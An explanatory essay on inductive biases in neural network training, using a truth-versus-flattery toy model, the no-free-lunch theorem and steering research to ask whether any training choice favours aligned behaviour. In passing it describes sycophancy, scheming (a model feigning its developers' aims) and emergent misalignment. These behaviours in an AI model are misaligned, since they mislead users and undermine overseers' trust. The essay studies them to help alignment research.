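# Inductive biases in neural network training, and whether any is privileged for good behaviour

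## What is an inductive bias, and how does it change what a trained model does?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, usually in many small steps, until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The examples are finite, but people may later give the network a practically unlimited range of inputs. How a trained network acts on inputs it was not trained on is called its generalisation. The examples alone do not determine this, so it also depends on the inductive bias, which is whatever leads training to one solution rather than others that fit the examples equally well.

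In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. Bias in this sense is not a defect. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the definition and goes through the argument behind it. Mitchell called the set of generalisations that agree with the examples the "version space". Since all of them fit the examples, a learner needs some other basis for choosing among them. If it added nothing to its examples, it would have a list of past cases and no prediction for a new one. The choice also matters, because at least one generalisation in the version space gets every new case wrong.

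A learner therefore needs some bias, and no bias suits every problem. This is roughly the no-free-lunch theorem, which *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) summarises as the claim that any learning algorithm generalises better on some distributions of data and worse on others. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that a small sample and a complex problem call for a stronger bias than a large sample and an easy problem.

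Inductive biases matter in practice for AI alignment, the work of producing models that reliably do what their developers intend. Developers of language models make many choices that carry an inductive bias, whether or not they make them for that reason. For example, they could train only a model's attention heads or only its MLP layers, two kinds of component described below. The model may fit the same examples either way, which raises the question of whether one choice is more likely to produce a well-behaved model, and whether any inductive bias can be known in advance to favour good behaviour.

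"Good behaviour" here means doing what the developers intend, including in situations that the training data do not cover. To be usable, this standard has to be explicit enough for a model to fail it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call an explicit statement of how a model should behave a "contract", and an evaluation on specially designed inputs that could show the model breaking the contract a "stress test". An ordinary test on held-out data from the same source as the training data checks only a narrow contract about average performance on data from that source.

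### An example with two weights

Suppose that a program scores candidate answers to a user's question. It has two inputs. The first, x1, is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is not; the second, x2, is 1 if the user will like the answer and 0 otherwise. The score is

w1·x1 + w2·x2,

and the developers intend it to follow truth. They have a single training example, an answer that is both true and welcome, so the input is (1, 1), and its target score is 2.

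Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits this example exactly, so the version space is a line. It includes (1, 1), (2, 0), (0, 2) and even (5, −3), which lowers an answer's score for being welcome.

Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, picks one point on that line. It starts from some initial weights, measures the error with a loss function, and repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to how steeply the loss changes with that weight. Suppose the loss is ½(w1 + w2 − 2)² and both weights start at zero. The slope with respect to each weight is w1 + w2 − 2, which is −2 at the start, so a step size of 0.1 raises both weights to 0.2. The score on the training example is now 0.4, and the error has shrunk from 2 to 1.6. Each later step shrinks the error by another fifth. Since the two weights always move together,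 they end at (1, 1).

If we hold w2 at zero and train only w1, the first weight has to close the whole gap, and the result is (2, 0). Training only w2 gives (0, 2). All three runs reach zero error on the only training example, but they score other answers differently. A true but unwelcome answer, (1, 0), scores 1 after the first run, 2 after the second and 0 after the third. The second run produced what the developers wanted, and the third produced a program that rewards flattery. These results would be reversed if x1 had marked welcome answers and x2 true ones.

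Such differences can arise even when no part of the model is frozen. Suppose we write w2 as 10b and train w1 and b together from zero. The program can still represent the same scoring rules, because any value of w2 corresponds to some value of b. But a small change in b changes the score ten times as much as an equal change in w1, so the slope for b is ten times as steep and each step moves b ten times as far. Since w2 is ten times b, w2 moves a hundred times as far as w1. Throughout training, then, w2 = 100·w1. The two must add up to 2, so w1 = 2/101, about 0.02, and w2 = 200/101, about 1.98. The true but unwelcome answer, which scored 1 when both weights were trained in their original form, now scores 0.02.

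| What gradient descent adjusts | Final (w1, w2) | Score of a true, unwelcome answer | Score of a false, welcome answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 and w2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| w1 only | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| w2 only | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| w1 and b, with w2 = 10b | about (0.02, 1.98) | 0.02 | 1.98 |

A general result explains the first and last rows. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) consider linear models with this type of loss and more weights than examples. If gradient descent reaches zero loss, it reaches the zero-loss solution closest to the initial weights in Euclidean distance, because every update is a combination of the training inputs. Here the only input is (1, 1), so the weights can move only along that direction, and their path meets the line of solutions at one point. The step size doesn't affect the endpoint as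 long as training converges. The run with b converges only if the step size is below about 0.02; otherwise it overshoots further each time.

When b replaces w2, gradient descent still finds the closest solution, but distance is now measured in w1 and b. Gradient descent therefore minimises w1² + (w2/10)² instead of w1² + w2², so a large w2 adds much less to the distance. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) works out the same dependence for a broad family of parameterisations. In this setting, gradient descent is biased towards small movements, and the size of a movement depends on the units chosen for the model's parameters.

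Some reparameterisations change the kind of solution that training finds, as well as its exact numbers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives an example with the input (1, 2) and the target 1. Gradient descent on the weights themselves, starting from zero, gives (0.2, 0.4), which uses both inputs. If each weight is instead written as the square of another number, and those numbers start very near zero, the solution approaches (0, 0.5), which ignores the first input. For a given gradient, squaring makes a weight change at a rate proportional to its own size, so both weights change slowly at first, and the one with the larger gradient moves well away from zero long before the other. Theorists call such effects "implicit regularisation". Zhao cautions that the term means the algorithm acts as though it preferred some solutions, and does not guarantee that those solutions generalise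 well.

None of this arithmetic transfers directly to a large network. Gunasekar and colleagues present linear models only as a way into the subject, and even for these models they find training algorithms whose endpoint depends on step size or momentum. But in large networks too, runs that are indistinguishable on the training data can differ completely elsewhere, and the cause may be a choice that nobody thought of as affecting behaviour.

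### Language models and how developers train them

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates text by sampling a token from those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of transformers that much later research on their internals uses.

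In a transformer, each token position has its own long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which begins as a representation of the token. The stream passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer (short for "multi-layer perceptron", an older and simpler kind of network). Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original representation and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last block, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

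An attention layer moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, using several attention heads that run in parallel. One part of each head's weights determines which positions it reads from, and a separate part determines what it copies and how it writes the copy. An MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately, through a large set of simple non-linear units, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions.

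Training only the attention heads can also change what the MLP layers do. Each layer's input depends on the outputs of earlier layers, so if training changes a head, the MLP layers after it receive different inputs and may give different outputs, even though their own weights stay the same. Training only one kind of component restricts which weights can change, but it can still affect how the other components behave.

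Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with the responses they want, and training raises the probability of those responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) points out that when the responses come from the model being trained, as in on-policy reinforcement learning, training can reinforce only what that model produces. A response that the pretrained model would practically never write therefore earns no reward, however good it is.

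The most common way to fine-tune a model without training all its weights is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It keeps the original weights fixed, adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W, and trains only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, A and B together hold 65,536, or one for every 256 in W. LoRA therefore restricts the changes that training can make and expresses them in new variables. In the two-weight example, this corresponds to both freezing weights and replacing w2 with something else.

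### Where the bias enters

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, built a close equivalent of the two-weight example for a real language model. Each of their 200 training examples has two input numbers and an answer, which is always both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and tested it on pairs for which the two rules disagree. For the pair 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The fine-tuned model followed the first rule on 65.3% of the tests and the second on 34.7%. Both rules fit every training example, so the split must come from something else in the model or its training. Its exact source is harder to identify, because the first number was also the one written in Chinese numerals and the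 one that called for addition, and a bias towards any of these three features would give the same result.

Architecture is the most familiar source of inductive bias. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* lists several standard designs with the assumption that each builds in. A convolutional network applies the same operation at every place in an image, so when an object shifts, the network's internal response shifts with it. A recurrent network applies the same operation at every time step. Attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs. Depth also matters, though the reasons are not always clear. In *Meta-Learning the Inductive Biases of Simple Neural Circuits* (2022), networks with two layers and networks with eight generalise differently after training on the same data.

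The initial weights are another. If the two-weight program starts at (1, 0) instead of (0, 0) and both weights are trained, it ends at (1.5, 0.5), with a score of 1.5 for the true but unwelcome answer. In larger networks the initial weights are partly random, which can matter a great deal. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. On the usual test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On one set of sentence pairs that swap subject and object, they scored between 0% and 66.2%. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Some copies had evidently learned that a sentence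 follows whenever all its words appear in the other, a shortcut that works well on the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image recognition, medical imaging and predictions from health records, where a change of random seed did not affect ordinary test scores but shifted the results of stress tests. They call such a training process underspecified, and distinguish this from failures where the training data reward the wrong cue. For example, doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they think is cancerous, and one image classifier learned to rely on the ink. A bias towards the lesion itself would have had to work against the data, whereas in an underspecified problem a bias towards the right cue does not reduce training accuracy. An inductive bias alone determines what a model learns only when the data support several solutions equally or almost equally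 well.

The optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into changes of weights, is another source of inductive bias. Some optimisers rescale the step for each weight so that steep and shallow slopes produce steps of similar size. In the version of the example with w2 = 10b, an optimiser that moved w1 and b by exactly equal amounts would end at about (0.18, 1.82) instead of (0.02, 1.98). In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another, with three optimisers. The networks trained with Shampoo, which takes account of how weights interact, forgot less of the earlier tasks than those trained with SGD (gradient descent on small random batches of examples) or AdamW (which rescales each weight's step separately). They also represented what they had learned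 in fewer dimensions. The experiment is tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues liken it to a thought experiment. Their practical point does not depend on it: the architecture of a large pretrained model is hard to change, but anyone who fine-tunes the model can change the optimiser.

Regularisation makes a preference explicit by adding a term to the loss. If the two-weight program's loss includes a very small penalty proportional to w1² + 100·w2², the weights end near (1.98, 0.02), the mirror image of the run with b. With a penalty proportional to w1² + w2², they would approach (1, 1) as the penalty's strength goes to zero, the same result that gradient descent gives without a penalty. The added term can also be based on a written statement of the preferred rule. Gao and colleagues put a statement of the rule they wanted before the training examples, and a statement of the rival rule before copies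 of the same examples. They rewarded the model for fitting the first set and penalised it for fitting the second. Trained on the same 200 examples in both cases and tested with neither rule stated, the model followed the first-number rule on 96.3% of tests when they wanted that rule, and the second-number rule on 100% when they wanted the other.

For language models, the pretrained weights may be the largest source of bias, since they already encode a great deal about text when fine-tuning begins. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tests this directly by pretraining versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on different amounts of text and fine-tuning them on tasks that could be solved equally well using a superficial feature of the sentence or a grammatical one. A bias towards the grammatical feature began to appear only beyond a billion words of pretraining. It grew with more text,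 although it varied considerably between pairs of features. All versions had learned to represent both kinds of feature from relatively little text, and the extra text changed which kind the model used when either would work.

The last source of inductive bias is the choice of which weights to train. In the two-weight program, this source is the easiest to understand because each weight has a known meaning. Freezing w2 prevents the program from learning anything about what users like. A developer who freezes the MLP layers of a transformer and trains only the attention heads also rules out some solutions and keeps others. But attention heads do not correspond to truth, or MLP layers to flattery. Attention heads move information and MLP layers transform it, and knowing this does not immediately tell the developer which of the remaining solutions behave as intended.

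## Why think that no inductive bias is obviously better for alignment?

The comparison between training only attention heads and training only MLP layers comes from an online discussion of sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. In 2023 Nina Rimsky reported in *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* that she could make a chat model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) more or less sycophantic by adding a fixed steering vector to its internal activations. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented that this kind of steering is roughly ordinary training on behaviour with a different inductive bias, and gave "just train attention heads instead of MLPs" as another example of a different bias. He had no particular reason to think the bias of steering was better than others, and he did not "really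 see why there would be a 'good' inductive bias in general". He allowed an exception for people who steer at several layers and use an understanding of what the model is computing there.

The remark was part of an argument that better feedback would remove this kind of sycophancy. Ordinary people can recognise it in the test questions that Rimsky used, so developers could tell raters to avoid rewarding it, show them a few good and bad examples, and train on prompts that often produce flattery. Greenblatt expected this to remove most of the measured sycophancy. He thinks the hard case is bad behaviour that raters cannot identify even with help from AI.

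In the two-weight program, the only training example was both true and welcome. Suppose a rater adds a true but unwelcome answer, (1, 0), with a target score of 2. Fitting both examples now requires w1 = 2 and w2 = 0. Gradient descent on both weights reaches these values, and so does the version with w2 = 10b. Training only w2 cannot fit the new example, and the developers would see the failure in the training loss. The choice of bias therefore matters mainly when raters cannot tell truth from flattery, which is also when developers have the least evidence about whether they chose well.

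### A reconstruction of the argument

Greenblatt did not set out a full argument for his remark about inductive biases, and the heads-versus-MLP example was only an aside. The following premises reconstruct an argument that would support it:

1. The training data leave behaviour open, because several solutions fit the data and act differently elsewhere.
2. Every way of training a network favours some of those solutions over others.
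3. A choice such as "train the heads, not the MLP layers" picks out parts of a network and makes no reference to conduct.
4. No known theory connects the parts that developers train with the conduct that results.

Therefore developers have no reason, before they run any tests, to expect better behaviour from one choice than from the other.

Premise 1 has good support in the cases where it applies, such as the 100 copies of BERT that performed similarly on an ordinary test but very differently on a special one. Premise 2 follows from Mitchell's point that a learner cannot generalise without some basis for choosing.

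Choices that look minor can matter. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) study grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to generalise only after much more training. They found that the speed of grokking in transformers depends strongly on the position of layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing through the network. They attribute this to how the position affects the network's learning of shortcuts and how widely its heads spread their attention. Isolating one bias is also difficult. Researchers can control how far training changes a network's internal features by adjusting the scale of its output layer, but Singh and colleagues found that the learning rate and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can confound this control.

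A developer cannot tell what a component computes just from knowing that it is an attention head. Huben and Morris (2023) prove in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that an attention head with an internal dimension of 1 can implement a single MLP unit, provided that the unit's non-linear function comes from a restricted class. This class includes SiLU, a common choice, and close approximations of ReLU and GeLU. An ordinary transformer can therefore be converted into one that has only attention heads, though it will need many more of them. Premise 3 would matter less if each kind of component had its own fixed job, because a developer could then reason from the component to the job, and perhaps from the job to conduct.

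However, this proof is about what heads can represent. Developers who train the existing heads of a pretrained model have far fewer heads than the proof uses, and those heads start from weights that already do something useful. Training heads and training MLP layers may therefore have quite different effects in practice.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which describes the current state of knowledge and could become false. The conclusion includes the words "before they run any tests" because test results could give developers a reason to prefer one bias even if nobody could explain them. For example, developers would have a reason to prefer heads-only training if it produced better behaviour in experiment after experiment.

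### Equality, ignorance and the lack of a universal best

The conclusion is that nobody knows in advance which bias is better. This is easy to confuse with the claim that all biases are equally good at producing the intended behaviour, or with the claim that no bias is best for every task. The claim that all biases are equally good is much the strongest of the three, and if it were true, the other two would follow.

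In the two-weight program, the same inductive bias can lead to different scores for a true, unwelcome answer, depending on what the inputs mark. Originally x1 marked true answers and x2 marked welcome ones. If we swap them, the training example is still (1, 1) with a target of 2, so every run takes the same steps as before and ends at the same weights. But a true, unwelcome answer is now (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), so its score changes.

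| What gradient descent adjusts | Final (w1, w2) | Score of a true, unwelcome answer if x1 marks truth | Score of the same answer if x2 marks truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 only | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| w2 only | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| w1 and w2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Under each labelling, one choice of weight gives the intended result and the other gives its opposite, so the two choices are not equally good. No row gives the intended score of 2 under both labellings, so none of these biases is best for every task. A developer who sees only the numbers cannot tell which labelling applies or, therefore, which weight to train, but could find out by looking up what x1 stands for.

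The swap works because w1 and w2 play identical roles in the formula. Attention heads and MLP layers play different roles, and that difference could favour one choice for some kinds of behaviour. The label swap therefore cannot prove that developers must remain ignorant about heads and MLP layers, so the argument still depends on premise 4.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The best-known formal result in this area is the no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in 1996 in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*.

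Answers to users can be true and welcome, true and unwelcome, false and welcome, or false and unwelcome. A rule either approves or rejects each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Suppose the training data show the developers approving true, welcome answers and rejecting both kinds of false answer. Two of the 16 rules fit these data, one that approves true, unwelcome answers and one that rejects them. A learner has to predict either approval or rejection for these answers, so it is right under exactly one of the two rules. If the two rules are equally likely, every learner has a 50% chance of being right, whatever its bias.

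Smaller training sets give the same average. The third column shows how many of the remaining rules match the learner's predictions on none, one, two or three of the unseen kinds of answer.

| Kinds of answer in the training data | Rules that fit | Rules under which the learner gets 0, 1, 2, 3 unseen kinds right | Average share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1, 1 | ½ |
| 2 | 4 | 1, 2, 1 | ½ |
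| 1 | 8 | 1, 3, 3, 1 | ½ |

Wolpert's general result is that, for any two learning algorithms, the first has lower expected error outside the training data on "as many" targets as the second does. A target is the function to be learned, such as the developers' rule. The result holds for error measures like zero-one loss, which counts each prediction as either right or wrong.

With other measures, some biases are better even on a uniform average. Suppose approval is 1, rejection is 0, and the penalty is the squared distance from the correct value. A learner that predicts ½ for true, unwelcome answers has a penalty of ¼ under both remaining rules. A learner that predicts 0 or 1 has a penalty of 0 under one rule and 1 under the other, which averages ½, so hedging is better when the developer knows nothing about the target. Training both weights in the two-weight program hedges similarly, with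 a score of 1 under both labellings. But developers who want an honest assistant would not be satisfied with one that gives truth and flattery equal weight.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, illustrates the theorem with two scientists who choose among the same set of learning algorithms. Both compare the algorithms by cross-validation, which tests each one on parts of the data held back from training. One then uses the algorithm with the lowest error, and the other uses the one with the highest. On a uniform average over all possible targets, the two do equally well on new cases. Nobody would choose the second method, and Wolpert says it is hard even to produce a target on which it does better. In his view, the preference for ordinary cross-validation must correspond to an assumption about which targets are likely, but nobody has managed to formalise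 it.

The reason for the theorem is clearer from a formula that Wolpert calls an inner product. To find how well a learner can expect to do, take the probability of each possible target given the data, multiply it by the learner's performance on that target, and add up the results. In the example with three kinds of answer seen, let p be the probability that the developers want to approve true, unwelcome answers. A learner that predicts approval is then right with probability

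p·1 + (1 − p)·0 = p,

and one that predicts rejection is right with probability 1 − p. The two are equal only when p is ½. If the developers want honest answers, p is close to 1 and the first learner is far better.

The theorem therefore supports the claim that no bias is best for every task, but it does not show that all biases are equally good on the tasks developers have. Those tasks do not come from a uniform distribution over all possible rules. The uniform average includes rules such as approving falsehoods on alternate days, which very few developers want an assistant to follow. Wolpert says that the theorems are in no way an argument for a uniform distribution, which is only a tool for proving other results.

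Wolpert, writing about search algorithms, also warns against dismissing the theorem on the grounds that real problems are not uniformly distributed. Even if they are not, it does not follow that any particular algorithm suits them. Knowing that p differs from ½ does not help someone who does not know whether it is higher or lower. He proves further that a search algorithm that does better than another on some distributions of problems must do correspondingly worse on the rest.

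Wolpert is similarly sceptical of proofs that seem to favour one algorithm whatever the distribution of problems. Many of these proofs fix the true target and average over possible training sets, whereas a real developer has one training set and does not know the target. They also often measure error over all inputs, including those in the training data. Such results give a reason to prefer one algorithm on new cases only if we make an assumption about which targets are likely.

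The formula also shows how the heads-versus-MLP argument differs from the no-free-lunch theorem. One part of the formula describes the problems and the other describes the learner. The theorem deals with ignorance about the problems. Developers who want truth instead of flattery know fairly well which target they want, at least in simple cases, but they don't know which solution the model will learn if they train its heads, or which it will learn if they train its MLP layers. The theorem can't answer that question, because it takes the learner's predictions as given.

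Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, reject the sceptical conclusion for another reason. They argue that the theorems treat learning algorithms as purely data-driven, so that every algorithm must have a built-in bias that needs justification. Many standard algorithms are better understood as depending on a model, a set of candidate solutions that someone supplies for each application. The bias is then an input that the person applying the algorithm can choose to suit the task.

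Freezing w2 is such a choice, and nobody has to show that training only w1 is good in general. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain well how a bias can be justified for a particular task. Premise 4 is that developers do not yet have such a justification for heads or MLP layers.

### Possible links between a training choice and conduct

At least one person has tried to explain why a particular bias might suit the shaping of behaviour. In the discussion of *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions* (2024), a post by Alex Turner following up Rimsky's work, one contributor suggested that a language model may be in different "moods" in different situations, and that steering may be especially good at changing moods, while fine-tuning rewires the model's internal routines.

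The contributor's analogy was a hungry person who has learned always to turn towards the doughnut shop at a certain crossing. The person learns nothing more from further rewards for that turn, but still wants doughnuts more when near the shop than when near the train station. If someone could measure the difference between the person's states in those two places and add it to the person's current state, the person would want doughnuts more everywhere. The contributor did not know whether language models work this way.

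If it is, it would be a counterexample to premise 4, because it would link a training method to how broadly behaviour changes. The bias would be towards broad changes in a trait, in whichever direction the developers choose, since they can add a vector to increase sycophancy or subtract the same vector to reduce it. This would not make steering good in general. It helps if the developers have chosen the right trait and their examples capture it, but otherwise it spreads the mistake more widely.

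Later in the discussion of *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, Greenblatt changed his mind on one point and accepted that steering can need fewer examples than LoRA fine-tuning in some cases. But a method that learns from few examples can still generalise in an unwanted way. He still saw no particular reason why adding vectors to activations would generalise "better", except that it might have specific, predictable properties that make it somewhat better in certain cases. He was most interested in tests where oversight is difficult and a weak supervisor's mistakes would make the model behave worse. In those cases, raters cannot simply correct the data.

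Greenblatt also thought it unclear exactly what properties developers should want generalisation to have. At a minimum, he wanted them to be able to choose and predict it more precisely. This is more modest than finding a bias that is good in itself, but the two-weight program shows why it could be enough. Training only w1 always produces a program that follows x1, which is harmful under one labelling and exactly right under the other. A developer who knows the labelling and how the choice of weight affects the program can get the intended result in either case.

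### Whether inductive bias is too low-level a notion

Some researchers doubt that inductive bias is the right concept for these questions. In machine learning, the term usually describes fairly simple preferences, such as for small weights or smooth functions. Scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, is a complex pattern of behaviour, and so is acting on the developers' intent. It is hard to see how a preference for small weights could imply anything about either.

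A reader raised this objection to a research agenda on how language models generalise, and the agenda's author largely agreed. The author therefore uses the term "generalisation propensities" instead of "inductive bias", and wants an empirical science that studies high-level tendencies directly. But the author expects this science to be consistent with existing theories of simpler kinds of generalisation and to draw on them. For example, a network may learn a policy more easily if its initial weights already contain machinery that the policy can reuse. Research on why networks lose their ability to learn might suggest ways to make good behaviour hard to remove by later fine-tuning. Toy models such as those in the grokking literature might show when a network learns a general policy rather than a specific one.

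Part of this disagreement is about words, since in Mitchell's broad sense even a pretrained model's tendency to act like a certain kind of character can count as a bias. But the disagreement is also about whether developers can predict complex behaviour from a choice described in terms of weights and layers. If they cannot, the objection makes premise 4 more plausible.

Such choices can still affect behaviour, since even writing w2 as 10b changed how the two-weight program scored answers. A developer can calculate that effect in advance, but nobody can do so for the attention heads of a large language model. The developer would have to train only the heads in one copy of the model and only the MLP layers in another, then compare how the two behave on inputs the training data did not cover.

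## What would make an inductive bias a good one for shaping behaviour?

Comparing heads-only and MLP-only training requires a measure of success. Suppose an intended behaviour and an unintended one fit the training data equally well. One training method has a better inductive bias for the intended behaviour than another if it gives higher odds of learning that behaviour. The odds are the number of training runs that learn the intended behaviour divided by the number that learn the unintended one.

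For example, developers might train a model 100 times with each of two methods, changing only the random seed between runs. If the old method produces the intended rule in 60 runs and its rival in 40, the odds of the intended rule are 60/40, or 1.5. If the new method produces the intended rule in 90 runs and its rival in 10, the odds are 90/10, or 9, which is six times as high.

Percentages would understate some improvements. Going from 90 intended runs to 99 adds only 9 runs in 100, but it removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, and the odds rise by a factor of 11. Odds also make it easy to combine a bias with evidence. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities,

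odds after training = odds before training × P(data | intended) / P(data | unintended).

Here P(data | intended) is the probability of the training data if the intended behaviour is correct. When both behaviours fit the data equally well, the two probabilities cancel, and the odds after training depend only on the learner's bias.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much evidence a bias can replace, though gradient descent does not follow it exactly. An example that is twice as probable under the intended behaviour as under its rival doubles the odds, so a bias that multiplies the odds by 6 has about the same effect as two or three such examples. A better bias therefore helps most in the case that worried Greenblatt, where raters cannot supply such examples.

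Some runs learn a mixture of behaviours. In the ambiguous arithmetic task of Gao and colleagues, for example, the odds that a test answer follows the first-number rule are about 1.9 to 1. Counting test answers takes less compute than counting runs, but a thousand answers from one run depend on the same random seed, so they are weak evidence about the training method.

### Other criteria, and where they conflict

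Developers train a model for many purposes and often retrain it, so they need more from a bias than good odds on one behaviour. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner describes the main difficulty in alignment as predictably controlling how an AI generalises. A method can be predictable even if none of 100 runs learns the intended behaviour. If developers can also reverse that result, as they could by training w1 instead of w2 in the two-weight program, the method is more useful than one that succeeds 60 times out of 100 for unknown reasons. The 100 copies of BERT lacked this predictability, since their scores on the special test depended on the seed.

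Another criterion is sample efficiency, or how few examples a method needs. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, a talk from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, explains that sample efficiency depends on bias because a few examples cannot single out the right solution by themselves.

Sample efficiency can conflict with tolerance of wrong labels. Suppose the odds of learning the intended behaviour rather than an unintended one start at 9, and each correctly labelled example that distinguishes the two multiplies the odds by 9 for a fast learner and by 2 for a slow one. Two such examples raise the odds to 729 and 36, so both learners nearly always acquire the intended behaviour. A wrong label divides the odds by the same factor, so two wrong labels would instead lower them to 1/9 and 2.25. The fast learner would then acquire the intended behaviour 10% of the time, and the slow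 learner 69%. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but systematic errors, such as those of raters who consistently prefer flattery, do not.

Good behaviour also has to survive later training and attempts to get round it. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues that developers now add values to a finished model as a surface layer, which people can easily circumvent. A bias that made good behaviour hard to remove would help, but it would also make the wrong behaviour harder to correct if developers discovered they had instilled it.

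Finally, a method may make the model less capable. A model that refuses every request never flatters anyone, but it is not useful. The research agenda *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* points to a less obvious conflict. Developers want skills to spread from the training examples to new tasks, but sometimes they need to train a model to do one thing that its usual rules forbid, without the change spreading further.

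### Amplifying the data or favouring good behaviour

A training method can be very likely to produce a well-behaved model without itself favouring good behaviour. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on honest answers to medical questions and then test its honesty about money. A model that is honest about everything would fit the training data, and so would a model that is honest only about medicine. A method with a bias towards broad generalisation will usually produce the model that is honest about everything. If the medical answers are dishonest, however, the same bias will usually produce a model that is dishonest about everything. A different bias might favour honesty whether or not the training answers are honest.

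Developers can tell these biases apart by swapping the good and bad data. They train with each method on honest answers, train again on dishonest answers to the same questions, and count the runs that are honest about money. The following results are invented to show the pattern.

| Method | Honest runs out of 100, after honest data | Honest runs out of 100, after dishonest data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 60 (odds 1.5) | 40 (odds 0.67) |
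| Method that amplifies the data | 90 (odds 9) | 10 (odds 0.11) |
| Method that favours honesty | 90 (odds 9) | 80 (odds 4) |

The two new methods look identical after training on honest data, since each multiplies the odds of honesty by 6. After training on dishonest data, the method that favours honesty still multiplies the odds by 6, but the amplifying method divides them by 6.

An amplifying bias suits developers who trust their data, but it is dangerous for those who cannot check theirs. A bias towards honesty offers some protection against bad data. It would also hinder researchers who want to train a deceptive model to study it, which is another conflict with control.

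Gao and colleagues in effect ran a version of this test. Their method could instil either of the two arithmetic rules, so it gave them control and had little bias towards either one. Researchers who study emergent misalignment run the bad-data half of the test on language models. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow domain leads to broadly bad behaviour.

### A fair comparison

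Suppose a heads-only model flatters users less than an MLP-only model, but also has a higher loss on the training examples. It may flatter less only because it has learned less of everything. To rule this out, developers should compare the two models at points in training where their losses are equal, both on the training examples and on ordinary held-out data.

Each method also needs its own tuning. A learning rate that works well for MLP layers may be a poor choice for attention heads, and Singh and colleagues found that learning rate and weight decay can distort comparisons of this kind. The ordinary fine-tuning baseline needs equally careful tuning, since a new method can easily beat a badly tuned one. Developers should choose these settings by performance on ordinary held-out data, because choosing them by the behaviour being tested indirectly trains for that behaviour.

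The precision of the estimate depends heavily on the number of seeds. With 100 runs per method, a change from 60 to 90 intended runs gives an estimated factor of 6, with a standard 95% interval from about 2.8 to 13. With 10 runs per method, a change from 6 to 9 gives the same estimate, but the interval runs from about 0.5 to 68, so the new method could be worse than the old one. Few laboratories can afford to train a large model 100 times, although fine-tuning small models that often is feasible.

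Developers should also test several behaviours, because success on one may be luck, as the swapped labels in the two-weight program showed. If a method improves honesty, caution and respect for instructions, and still does so after the data are exchanged, its success would be much harder to explain as a lucky match between a bias and one task.

### Generalisation propensity evaluations

*Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* proposes to turn such comparisons into a research programme. A "generalization propensity" is a model's tendency to learn one policy rather than another when both achieve a similar loss. The paper proposes measuring it with "generalization propensity evaluations", which combine a narrow training signal with a test for a broader trait. In the medical example, the fine-tuning set is the training signal and the questions about money are the test. The paper's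 standard example is emergent misalignment.

Researchers would use many of these evaluations to build something like a personality profile of a model. They would then change the training process and see how the profile changes. Possible changes include filtering the pretraining data, training the model to express a chosen character, and gradient routing, which confines what a model learns from certain data to chosen parts of the network. The agenda also includes studying how these changes combine. For instance, filtering bad text out of the pretraining data might work by itself but make the model harder to align later.

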